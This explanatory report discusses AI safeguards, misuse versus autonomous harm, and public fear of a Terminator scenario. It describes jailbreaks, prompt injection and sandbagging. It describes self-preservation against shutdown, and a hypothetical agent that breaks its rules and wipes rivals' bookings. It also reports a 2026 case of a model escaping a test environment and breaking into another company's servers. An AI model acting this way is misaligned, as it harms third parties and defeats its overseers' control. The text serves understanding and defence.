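# Whether AI can be kept from destructive uses, and how close it is to the autonomous threat people fear

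## The two questions and the ideas needed to answer them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human intelligence, such as writing, programming or planning. A destructive use of AI is one intended to kill or injure people, or to seriously damage property, infrastructure or institutions. Much of the work AI does can also serve destructive purposes. For example, a program that finds software flaws for the people who repair them will find the same flaws for people who want to break in.

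This report addresses two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether developers and governments can build, restrict or govern capable AI systems so that nobody uses them to destroy. The second is how close present systems are to the self-directed destructive machine that people fear, which most people picture as the Terminator. Answering one does not answer the other. A terrorist could get help from a model that never does anything unasked, and keeping terrorists away from a model would not prevent it from doing damage inside the company that built it. AI systems also change within months, so any answer to the second question holds only for the date it is given.

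### What an AI model is, and how it becomes an agent

A large AI model is a neural network, a very big mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers don't write its skills in by hand but train it on data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes the process. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, the model processes this data and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. For a text model, these are mostly errors in predicting what comes next. Post-training then shapes the result, partly with examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises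 others. Finally, developers join the model to other software, such as a chat window, filters and web search, to make an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models.

Developers therefore influence a model's behaviour but cannot fully choose or predict it. The finished model is a file of numbers, called parameters, and anyone who has the file can run it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

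On its own, an AI model only returns an output for an input. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, and it carries out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The software that connects the model to the tools, called scaffolding, runs in a loop. It gives the model the goal and a list of tools, and the model writes the next step, such as a computer command. The scaffolding runs the command and returns the result, and the model writes another step, until the task is done or something stops it. Many models also produce intermediate text before each answer, called a chain of thought, which people can read for signs of trouble. What an agent can affect depends heavily on the scaffolding, so the same model may draft letters for one customer and run servers for another.

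### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting harm. The earliest safeguards apply to the training data. Developers can remove dangerous material, such as detailed virology, so that the model never learns it, but people who make vaccines want the same knowledge.

Developers can also train a model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It can be as simple as rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they create jailbreaks themselves and train the model to resist them.

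Other safeguards are part of the service around the model. A misuse classifier is a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Staff can watch accounts for patterns that no single request reveals. With agents, the operator can also confine the work to a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or require a person to approve certain steps before the scaffolding runs them.

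A developer separately decides who can use a model. It can keep the model in-house, offer it to vetted customers, or open it to everyone. In each case it has to guard the weights, because a thief can run a stolen model outside the developer's service. Publishing the weights lets anyone do the same. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, and that users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. The only safeguards that come with the weights are those the developer built in through the data and training, and users can try to remove some of these with further training.

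Law can influence people's behavior at all of these points. It can require developers to test and report, make them liable for damage, and punish users. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described risk management as still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were making some practices legally required. Some protection also comes from outside AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, includes the readiness of society. For example, an attacker gains less from a capable model if operators quickly repair the weak points of a power grid. Developers usually combine several such layers of protection because they assume each has gaps.

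### Three routes to destruction

Public debate mixes three ways in which AI could destroy.

- Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. A dismissed engineer asks a model how to shut down the pumps of the waterworks that sacked him.
- Autonomous harmful action is a harmful act by an AI agent that no person asked for. An agent has orders to keep a haulage firm's lorries on time and a rule against touching other firms' computers; it breaks into the port's booking system and wipes the rivals' reservations.
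- An accident is harm that neither a person nor the system was steering towards. An agent in charge of a chemical store works from an outdated plan, opens the wrong valve and fills a workshop with chlorine.

Nobody asked for the chlorine either, so the lack of a request doesn't distinguish an accident from autonomous harmful action. Shah and colleagues distinguish them by whether the system knew that it was causing harm its developer did not intend. They use "know" very broadly, to include even a bias that training has made instinctive. The record often helps in judging this. The haulage agent had the rule among its instructions, while nothing available to the chemical agent indicated that the plan was wrong.

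The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In misuse, the adversary is a person, and a perfectly obedient model helps that person do harm. For harmful actions a model takes on its own, Shah and colleagues propose limiting its access and monitoring it constantly, as a security department would with an employee who may be a spy. Accidents involve no adversary, and ordinary safety engineering (testing, independent checks, gradual introduction) does much to prevent them.

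Other papers divide the risks differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a category for systemic risks, which emerge from AI's entanglement with complex institutions and which no single actor intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists several such schemes, with between two and six categories each. Real cases can also be hard to classify. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page to make an AI agent that reads it act against its owner's interests, which security researchers call prompt injection. To the owner this looks like autonomous action, but it is misuse because a person intended it. Shah and colleagues count as misuse only what goes against the developer's intent, so their definition excludes a military weapon that kills as its maker designed it to, though this is plainly a destructive use.

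### The film as five claims

In the Terminator films, the American military puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its strategic defences. Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. It then hunts the survivors with armed machines, and sends some of them back in time to kill the people the human resistance will depend on.

Curtin's *Apocalypse Delayed* quotes two scholars who call references to the story ubiquitous in the study of autonomous weapons. Apart from the time travel, the story contains five claims that researchers can test separately.

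1. The system acts against its instructions. The thing to find out is whether AI agents break explicit rules or resist correction when they have the chance, and under what conditions.
2. It is capable enough to do great damage. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, suggest a scale for this: tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The skills they list as dangerous include breaking into computers, deceiving people, acquiring weapons and planning over long periods.
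3. It can keep itself running. An agent would have to copy its weights to other machines, buy or steal computing power, and escape notice. A set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission is a rogue deployment.
4. It commands physical force. Skynet had missiles because people had connected it to them, so this claim concerns the decisions of armies and firms at least as much as the abilities of a model.
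5. People cannot stop it. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Whether it comes about depends on the defenders too: an agent that runs free in a neglected network may last minutes in a well-guarded one.

The film's scenario requires all five in the same system. In reality, some can hold without the others, and a system for which only the second holds is already a serious tool for misuse. The threat also doesn't depend entirely on the fourth. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* argues that a superhuman system would need only an internet connection, not a robot body, since it could pay or manipulate people to act for it.

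Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives a similar breakdown for human extinction in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support. His team studied whether such an attempt could succeed, not whether any system would make one. Extinction is also much harder to cause than lesser destruction, so an AI that didn't meet all four conditions could still kill a great many people.

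### Harm without malice

None of the five claims mentions hatred or consciousness. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, regards both as distractions. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the sense that it steers toward its target, which makes it dangerous even though it isn't conscious. Engineers who flood an anthill to build a dam harm the ants without hating them.

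The technical term for the problem is misalignment, a tendency to act in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it arises. In the first, the stated goal is a poor substitute for the real one. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of reported faults can succeed by switching off the reporting. In the second, the stated goal is sound, but the model learns a different one in training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate but was pursuing the wrong goal, which is more worrying in a powerful system than incompetence.

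Self-preservation might appear in a similar way. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports an argument from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve whatever goal people gave it. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* criticises films for treating a will to dominate as a natural result of intelligence, and finds no reason why a machine would want to take over the world. The main question is whether survival has to be a drive in its own right or can follow from almost any task. Hinton's argument requires only the second, but it concerns what a sufficiently intelligent agent would do, and experiments are needed to show how existing agents behave.

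### "Can it?" and "would it?"

Shevlane and colleagues argued that testers should separately measure whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it has the propensity, or tendency, to use them harmfully. A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries, while a behavioural test measures what it does when it has the opportunity to cause harm.

Testing what a model can do and testing what it tends to do call for almost opposite methods. In a capability test, the testers help as much as they can, with clear orders, good tools and repeated attempts, because they are looking for the upper limit. A success is close to conclusive, but a failure is weaker evidence, since the testers may have set the model up badly or the model may have performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In a behavioural test, an order to do harm would ruin the result. The setting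 has to be realistic and the instructions clear, because the outcome can be distorted if the model recognises the test, plays a role or receives ambiguous instructions (*Instrumental Choices*, 2026). Behaviour also changes with circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that results on what an agent tends to do can go out of date when it works in an open, changing environment, and that the less a deployer knows about the conditions of use, the more it has to rely on capability.

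Capability and propensity also require different mathematical models. A system is more likely to succeed at a task the further its ability exceeds the task's difficulty. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a mathematical model for propensities, in which a system can miss the right answer by having too much or too little of a trait. One of its items is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a system that aims for the highest average should choose the 50% chance, which it could miss by being too timid or too reckless. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 traits, including need for power and risk aversion.

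How much each test matters depends on the route to harm. In misuse, a person supplies the intention, so the risk depends on the model's capability and the strength of its safeguards. Autonomous harmful action requires capability, propensity and an opening, meaning access that people have given the agent to something that matters. Where propensity is uncertain, Shevlane and colleagues advise treating a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned.

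### The kinds of evidence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges a study by whether it measures the property it names, whether it covers enough of that property, and whether its result would hold outside the study. These three standards apply well beyond the paper's subject, and no single kind of evidence does well on all of them.

- Opinion surveys record what people fear, which shapes politics whether or not the fear is sound.
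- Theory can establish what a safeguard would have to achieve, and sometimes that it cannot achieve it, before anyone builds it.
- Tests of safeguards, often by red teams whose job is to attack a system, measure how much effort it takes to get past a defence.
- Trials with people measure uplift: how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with other resources such as web search.
- Reports of misuse prove that a given harm has happened, though they miss whatever nobody noticed.
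- Military practice reveals how much control over force people have actually handed to machines.
- Capability tests of agents estimate how much they could do alone, often as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%.
- Behavioural tests let experimenters vary one condition at a time and so find out what makes an agent break its rules.
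- Incidents involving real systems can establish that a behaviour occurs outside a staged scene, but seldom how common it is.
- Expert judgement reaches questions that no test yet covers, such as how likely loss of control is in the coming decades.

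## What the public fears, and what the Terminator image does to opinion

Much of the recent polling on AI and destruction comes from the United States, and it finds a great deal of fear, though how much depends on the question. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presented a poll for the magazine The Argument in which 27% of voters called it likely that AI would cause human extinction. About four months later, 73% of adults in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Other results fall in between, including those from a survey about technology in general by the polling company YouGov, an earlier YouGov poll for Yahoo News recounted in SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and a September poll covered in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans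 see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

| Source | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Worried answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmarterArticles | October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov | February–March 2026, 2,177 adults | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% somewhat or very concerned |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
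| Anadolu Agency | Reported 16 September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity | About two-thirds at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

One person could give very different answers to these questions without contradicting themselves. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would not call it likely, but might call the risk moderate, given what is at stake, and could easily be concerned that AI might "potentially" threaten survival. "Concerned" is especially loose, because it can mean that people expect an event or only that they would find it terrible. So the rise from 27% in June to 73% in September is not evidence that fear nearly tripled. Even the two polls that both asked about likelihood differ by 26 points, and the later figure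 is lower.

Headlines exaggerate the answers further, for example by calling people "terrified" when they see a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) apparently covered the same September poll as Anadolu Agency. Landymore attributes the poll to Politico.

People are also rather quick to call catastrophes likely. In an older YouGov survey about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The figure was 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God, and 25% for an alien invasion. Giving such an answer takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to acting on the risk.

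Tracking answers to the same question over time is more informative than comparing answers to different questions. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026, while it rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Both groups live with the same AI systems, so a gap that opens between them must come partly from something else, such as whom they trust. That is a good reason not to use public opinion to measure danger, although people may still be right to be afraid even if their reasons are poor.

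### Machines, or the people who use them

Quinnipiac also asked which of two threats concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. These options roughly correspond to misuse and autonomous harmful action, so more people chose misuse, despite films like The Terminator.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that most Americans also worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report on the September survey, says about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost the same share wanted the government to protect workers.

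Public unease about military AI extends to uses far less extreme than killer robots. CBS News (2026) and YouGov surveyed 2,500 adults in March and found scepticism about the armed forces using AI even to analyse military and intelligence data. People who wouldn't let AI handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose this use, so some of the opposition may reflect a general distrust of AI rather than a view about war.

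More people worry about nearer harms than about extinction. The YouGov survey of February and March gives the fairest comparison because it asked the same people about several dangers. It found that 41% were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 84% about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in the last week of June and found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. Semafor reports a similar result from Gallup and Bentley University, with nearly eight in ten expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs within a decade.

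The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey with unusually clear wording. Between 16 June and 19 July, the center asked 1,320 adults what impact AI would have on various areas over the next ten years. Sixty-nine percent expected a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs and 51% on the accuracy of online news. In an earlier wave, 57% expected a positive effect on medical research. On AI's overall impact on the country, 39% chose negative and 35% chose an equal balance of good and bad. Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose between more harm and more good in their daily lives, and 53% said more harm. The two questions have different subjects, but Quinnipiac's lack of a middle option probably accounts for some of the difference.

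### A fear that few people vote on

In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. 25% of the sample thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but still left it out of their top two. The importance people give an issue, which pollsters call salience, predicts political pressure better than agreement with an alarming statement does.

The pattern was similar in Europe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But when asked about AI's effects, 60% worried about relationships and 57% about jobs.

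By contrast, *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a later survey, published in October 2026, ranked AI above a loved one becoming seriously ill among Americans' fears. Opinion may have changed during 2026, but people may also answer differently when asked what frightens them than when asked what the government should deal with.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

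Some critics of extinction warnings argue that they draw attention away from damage AI is already doing, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its present threats, and others about its possible benefits. If the critics were right, reading about catastrophe should have made people less worried about present harms.

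The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe, but they remained concerned about present problems, and more so than about catastrophe. The experiments were large and randomized, so they are strong evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry. Extinction could still crowd out other subjects in newspapers, which have limited space, and in legislatures, which have limited time. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than years of coverage.

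Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find which fears about AI would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Forcing a choice prevents people from rating everything as very important.

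Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children, all three of which did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so a single one could greatly affect the average. One about an AI therapist who made a user doubt reality lowered the average for mental health.

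Trippenbach and colleagues give three possible explanations for the weak result: people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The test can't distinguish between these, because it ranks messages without examining why people chose them. The ranking is also relative, so last place doesn't mean no effect, and nobody recorded whether respondents later signed anything. The result does support a narrower conclusion, consistent with the Zurich experiments, that extinction headlines can make people more afraid of extinction and still be a poor way to get them to write to their representative.

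### The argument over the film

Many people who warn about AI would like journalists to stop mentioning the Terminator. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that the risk doesn't look much like the film, and that stories of robots developing a "deep loathing for humanity" make the whole subject seem ridiculous. The writer Sam Harris called spontaneous malice a cartoon fear that nobody in the field holds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on AI risk, complained that every article carries a picture of the Terminator. Trippenbach and colleagues are more moderate. They grant that films help people imagine loss of control, but argue that the heroes and killer robots lead audiences to think of it as something that belongs in superhero stories.

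skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Piper, Harris and Yudkowsky and argues that they have misremembered the plot. Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film a character explains that it "saw all people as a threat", and in the second it is fighting off the attempt to shut it down. That is self-preservation in the service of other ends, as in Hinton's argument. For skluug the real worry needs only two premises, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals, and both are in the film. Time travel is an obvious difference, but nobody who asks whether AI risk is like Terminator is asking about time travel.

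The post also argues that admitting the resemblance to the film is more honest. If an expert denies it and then describes machines that kill everyone, listeners will suspect that they have misunderstood or that the expert is hiding something. People find the film silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, so a speaker who believes this could happen gains little by rejecting the comparison.

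skluug is right about Skynet's motive in the script, but the comparison is less helpful for understanding how a disaster would unfold. skluug describes the film as a fairly faithful picture of one scenario, in which a single system quickly becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone, and acknowledges that other researchers expect something different. Paul Christiano, for example, has described a world that comes to depend on many AI systems that seek influence, including military power, and then fail together. The film is also little help in thinking about misuse, which Quinnipiac's respondents feared more. An expert could reasonably say that the comparison holds for why AI might turn on us but not for most of the rest.

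There is little evidence on whether the image would win support. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how asteroid defence gained political backing around the time of the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. But the films followed a real event, a comet's recent collision with Jupiter. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly say that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved an audience that knew about Hiroshima and included many people who had lived through the bombing of cities. If they are right, AI extinction did badly in October 2025 partly because nothing in people's experience resembled it, and a serious real incident could change that.

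### Generals and the Terminator

The film also comes up in arguments about weapons. In a 2018 survey experiment on American attitudes to "killer robots", Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had seen more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to fully autonomous weapons. This particular finding is a correlation, and people who watch many such films may differ from others in ways that also affect their politics.

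Among American defence officials, the same image has served as a reason to keep up with rivals. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) gives examples. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", asking what happens when a machine can inflict mortal harm and how anyone will know what is in its mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster, even if they decide badly. Work's question turns the image into an argument for speed, because no country wants to face such weapons without having its own.

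Reynolds' main objection is that the Terminator image hides more ordinary uses of AI. Officials were already bringing AI into intelligence analysis, command and the choice of targets, through programmes such as Project Maven, which processes data for military decisions. These uses affect who lives and who dies, though they look nothing like the film. The quotations show that senior people talked about AI in terms of the Terminator, but not that anyone neglected a nearer problem as a result. Work and Selva were at least discussing a real issue, the delegation of lethal decisions to machines. The Zurich experiments give some reason to doubt the general claim that distant fears crowd out nearer ones, though a procurement budget, like newspaper space, is more clearly limited than a person's capacity for worry.

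### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, Hürriyet Daily News' *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears* reported that 22 July had become known as "Skynet Day". The article quoted a 2024 remark by James Cameron, who directed the first two Terminator films, that the Skynet problem "is an actual thing". It also compared the break-in to the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* learning to open a door.

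The comparison quickly conveys that a system did something nobody asked for, which is the most important point for readers to grasp. But the article also cites Gospel and Lavender, Israeli programs that suggest targets for people to strike, as further examples of reality approaching the film. Those programs did what their owners wanted. Grouping them with the Hugging Face break-in under "Skynet" leads readers to look for one remedy when two are needed, since a better-behaved model would not have restrained the people choosing the targets. The article also describes technology becoming "self-aware", which the break-in did not require.

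It is hard to tell how much all this changed opinion. In a late September Quinnipiac poll, taken after further public warnings about rogue agents, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March. That question was only about daily life, and fear of extinction may have changed differently.

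## Arguments for and against the claim that capable AI can be kept from destructive uses

Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control. Researchers were arguing about whether anyone can do this long before there was much evidence. Some of their arguments are about whether an AI system would ever set out to destroy anything, and others are about whether a safeguard can stop people from using one to do so.

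### Intelligence without ambition

In a 2019 Scientific American article, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador criticised films for linking intelligence with a will to dominate. They argued that humans have both because intelligence helped our ancestors rise within a group, but that intelligence doesn't create the urge to dominate any more than horns do. Orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Because AI systems never went through natural selection, LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to have a survival instinct, and think their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view in *We’re told to fear robots*, published in Popular Science, where he attributes the fear to a confused idea of intelligence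 based more on Nietzsche's will to power than on science.

This is a good argument that a capable system needn't be hostile, but it is weaker on whether developers get the goals they intend. The agent that learned to go to the coin's old spot had no evolutionary past, yet it still learned the wrong goal. The argument also doesn't rule out misuse, as LeCun and Zador accept. They expect people to weaponise AI and think humans alone would be to blame.

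Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a different reason for optimism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. A deceptive model could behave well until it was trusted, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for. Their argument holds only if early failures do little damage. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still being tested, so a capable system can damage other people's property before anyone has decided to trust it.

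### How much of a model's knowledge is dangerous

Developers who remove dangerous material from the training data assume that dangerous knowledge is a small and easily separated part of what a model learns, so they can cut it out and lose little. A model can, for example, translate Finnish, prepare a tax return and explain photosynthesis without knowing anything a poisoner would need.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) notes that many questions about biology or computer security are harmless to answer in outline but might be dangerous to answer in full. It proposes training a model to focus on whether its answer is safe, instead of refusing based on the request, so that it can give the harmless part and leave out the rest. This training made answers to ambiguous requests safer, and the model did about as well as before on openly malicious ones.

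Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the dangerous part is so easy to separate. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the hard parts of making a biological weapon are obtaining materials, keeping cultures alive and avoiding infection. Most questions about these tasks are ordinary questions about laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to guarantee that it never helps a bioterrorist.

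A correction to the same essay suggests when excluding a whole topic is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed sexual images made without the consent of the person shown as something a model could refuse to produce. A reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person consented, so it would have to refuse all intimate images. Many developers do block them all, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. So the argument for excluding a topic works best for dangerous material that has few legitimate uses. The exact synthesis of a nerve agent probably fits that description, but advice on growing cells has too many legitimate uses.

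### Imperfect layers

People keep many hazardous technologies fairly safe by combining safeguards that each fail some of the time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes this principle, which engineers call defence in depth. Nuclear plants, for example, need reliable reactors, but also surveillance and emergency plans in case something goes wrong. The safeguards are often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which an accident happens only when the holes line up.

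How much layered safeguards help depends on whether they miss the same requests. Suppose three safeguards each miss 5% of destructive requests. If the misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%, of those requests get past all three, which is one in 8,000. If all three miss the same requests, 5% get through, and two of the safeguards add nothing. Most real systems probably fall somewhere in between. For example, if the second safeguard misses half of what the first missed, and the third misses half of what remains, 1.25% get through, a hundred times the share for independent misses.

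Three filters that read the same text and learned from similar examples may well all fail on the same rewording. A text filter, an identity check and a chemical supplier who asks about odd orders are more likely to fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. For example, if making a product safer also makes it noticeably worse, a developer may be unwilling to do it, whichever technique is involved.

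Their analysis was theoretical and mainly concerned harm by the AI itself, so it doesn't show how often safeguards against misuse fail together. But their practical advice applies to misuse too. A mediocre safeguard that fails in different circumstances from the others can add more protection than a better one that fails in the same circumstances.

Nuclear safety is also an imperfect comparison, because a reactor doesn't search for holes in its safeguards as an attacker does. Internet security is a closer one. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) recounts its history. Worms spreading through networks did billions of dollars in damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, automating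 their testing and getting better at distributing repairs. These defences worked without restrictions on computers.

This shows that layered defences can work against intelligent opponents. But the defenders learned from years of successful attacks, which society could tolerate because websites can be restored. We couldn't learn to stop engineered epidemics in the same way.

### The same skill for attack and defence

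Knowledge or technology is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask language models about security, gives the example of one person asking a model to polish a scam email and another asking it to write a reply that baits a scammer. Some attackers' and defenders' questions are so similar that the model has little basis for telling them apart. Refusing more of these questions hurts defenders and refusing fewer helps attackers, so the study recommends measuring both kinds of error together.

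The overlap between harmful and legitimate uses is especially large in computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs have for years found software flaws far better than unaided humans can, and that anyone could download them. These programs became core tools for defenders, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing. If developers now made AI models useless at finding flaws, defenders would lose that help, while determined attackers would train their own models. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. The government later lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

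The case against restriction is strong for software because someone who finds a flaw can often repair it quickly. It is weaker in biology, where learning how to make a pathogen more contagious doesn't provide a vaccine against it.

A developer can also try to find out who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting a model's answers into categories and checking that the user has the right credentials for each one. A verified virologist could then get an answer that an unverified user couldn't. The check can't rely only on what the user types, because anyone can claim to be a virologist.

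The title is an overstatement. People steal credentials, some attackers have genuine ones, and nobody checks credentials when a user runs an open-weight model at home. But checking them is still a real improvement, because an attacker who once needed only a plausible story would now need a false identity as well.

### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that whether an answer does harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment, may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could therefore be made to refuse to write all phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any email.

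Disinformation poses a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading stories on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could therefore ask even a truthful model for accurate summaries and add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and browsers.

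They do make exceptions for material that is harmful whatever its user intends, such as sexual images of children. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that ruling out either entirely is unhelpful. That seems right, and the growing use of agents strengthens the case for measures in the model. A model that writes one email gets very little information about the scheme it may be part of, but an agent that runs a whole phishing campaign has to handle the target list, the fake page and the stolen passwords.

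An attacker can limit what the model sees by dividing the project into separate tasks. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attack in which each task looks innocent and only the attacker's own software contains the plan. Dividing a project this way requires knowing how the parts fit together, so it is probably harder for a novice than for an expert.

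According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a monitor has to judge whether a whole sequence of requests adds up to something harmful, because nobody can list every harmful intention in advance. It should flag the user once there is enough evidence but before the harm takes place, and it gets no credit for flagging too early.

### Why rare events make accurate classifiers look bad

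Destructive requests are presumably a tiny share of all requests, which makes them hard to pick out even with a very accurate classifier. If a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them destructive, a classifier that catches 99% of the destructive requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 99 destructive requests and about 10,000 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
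| Destructive requests | 99 | 1 |
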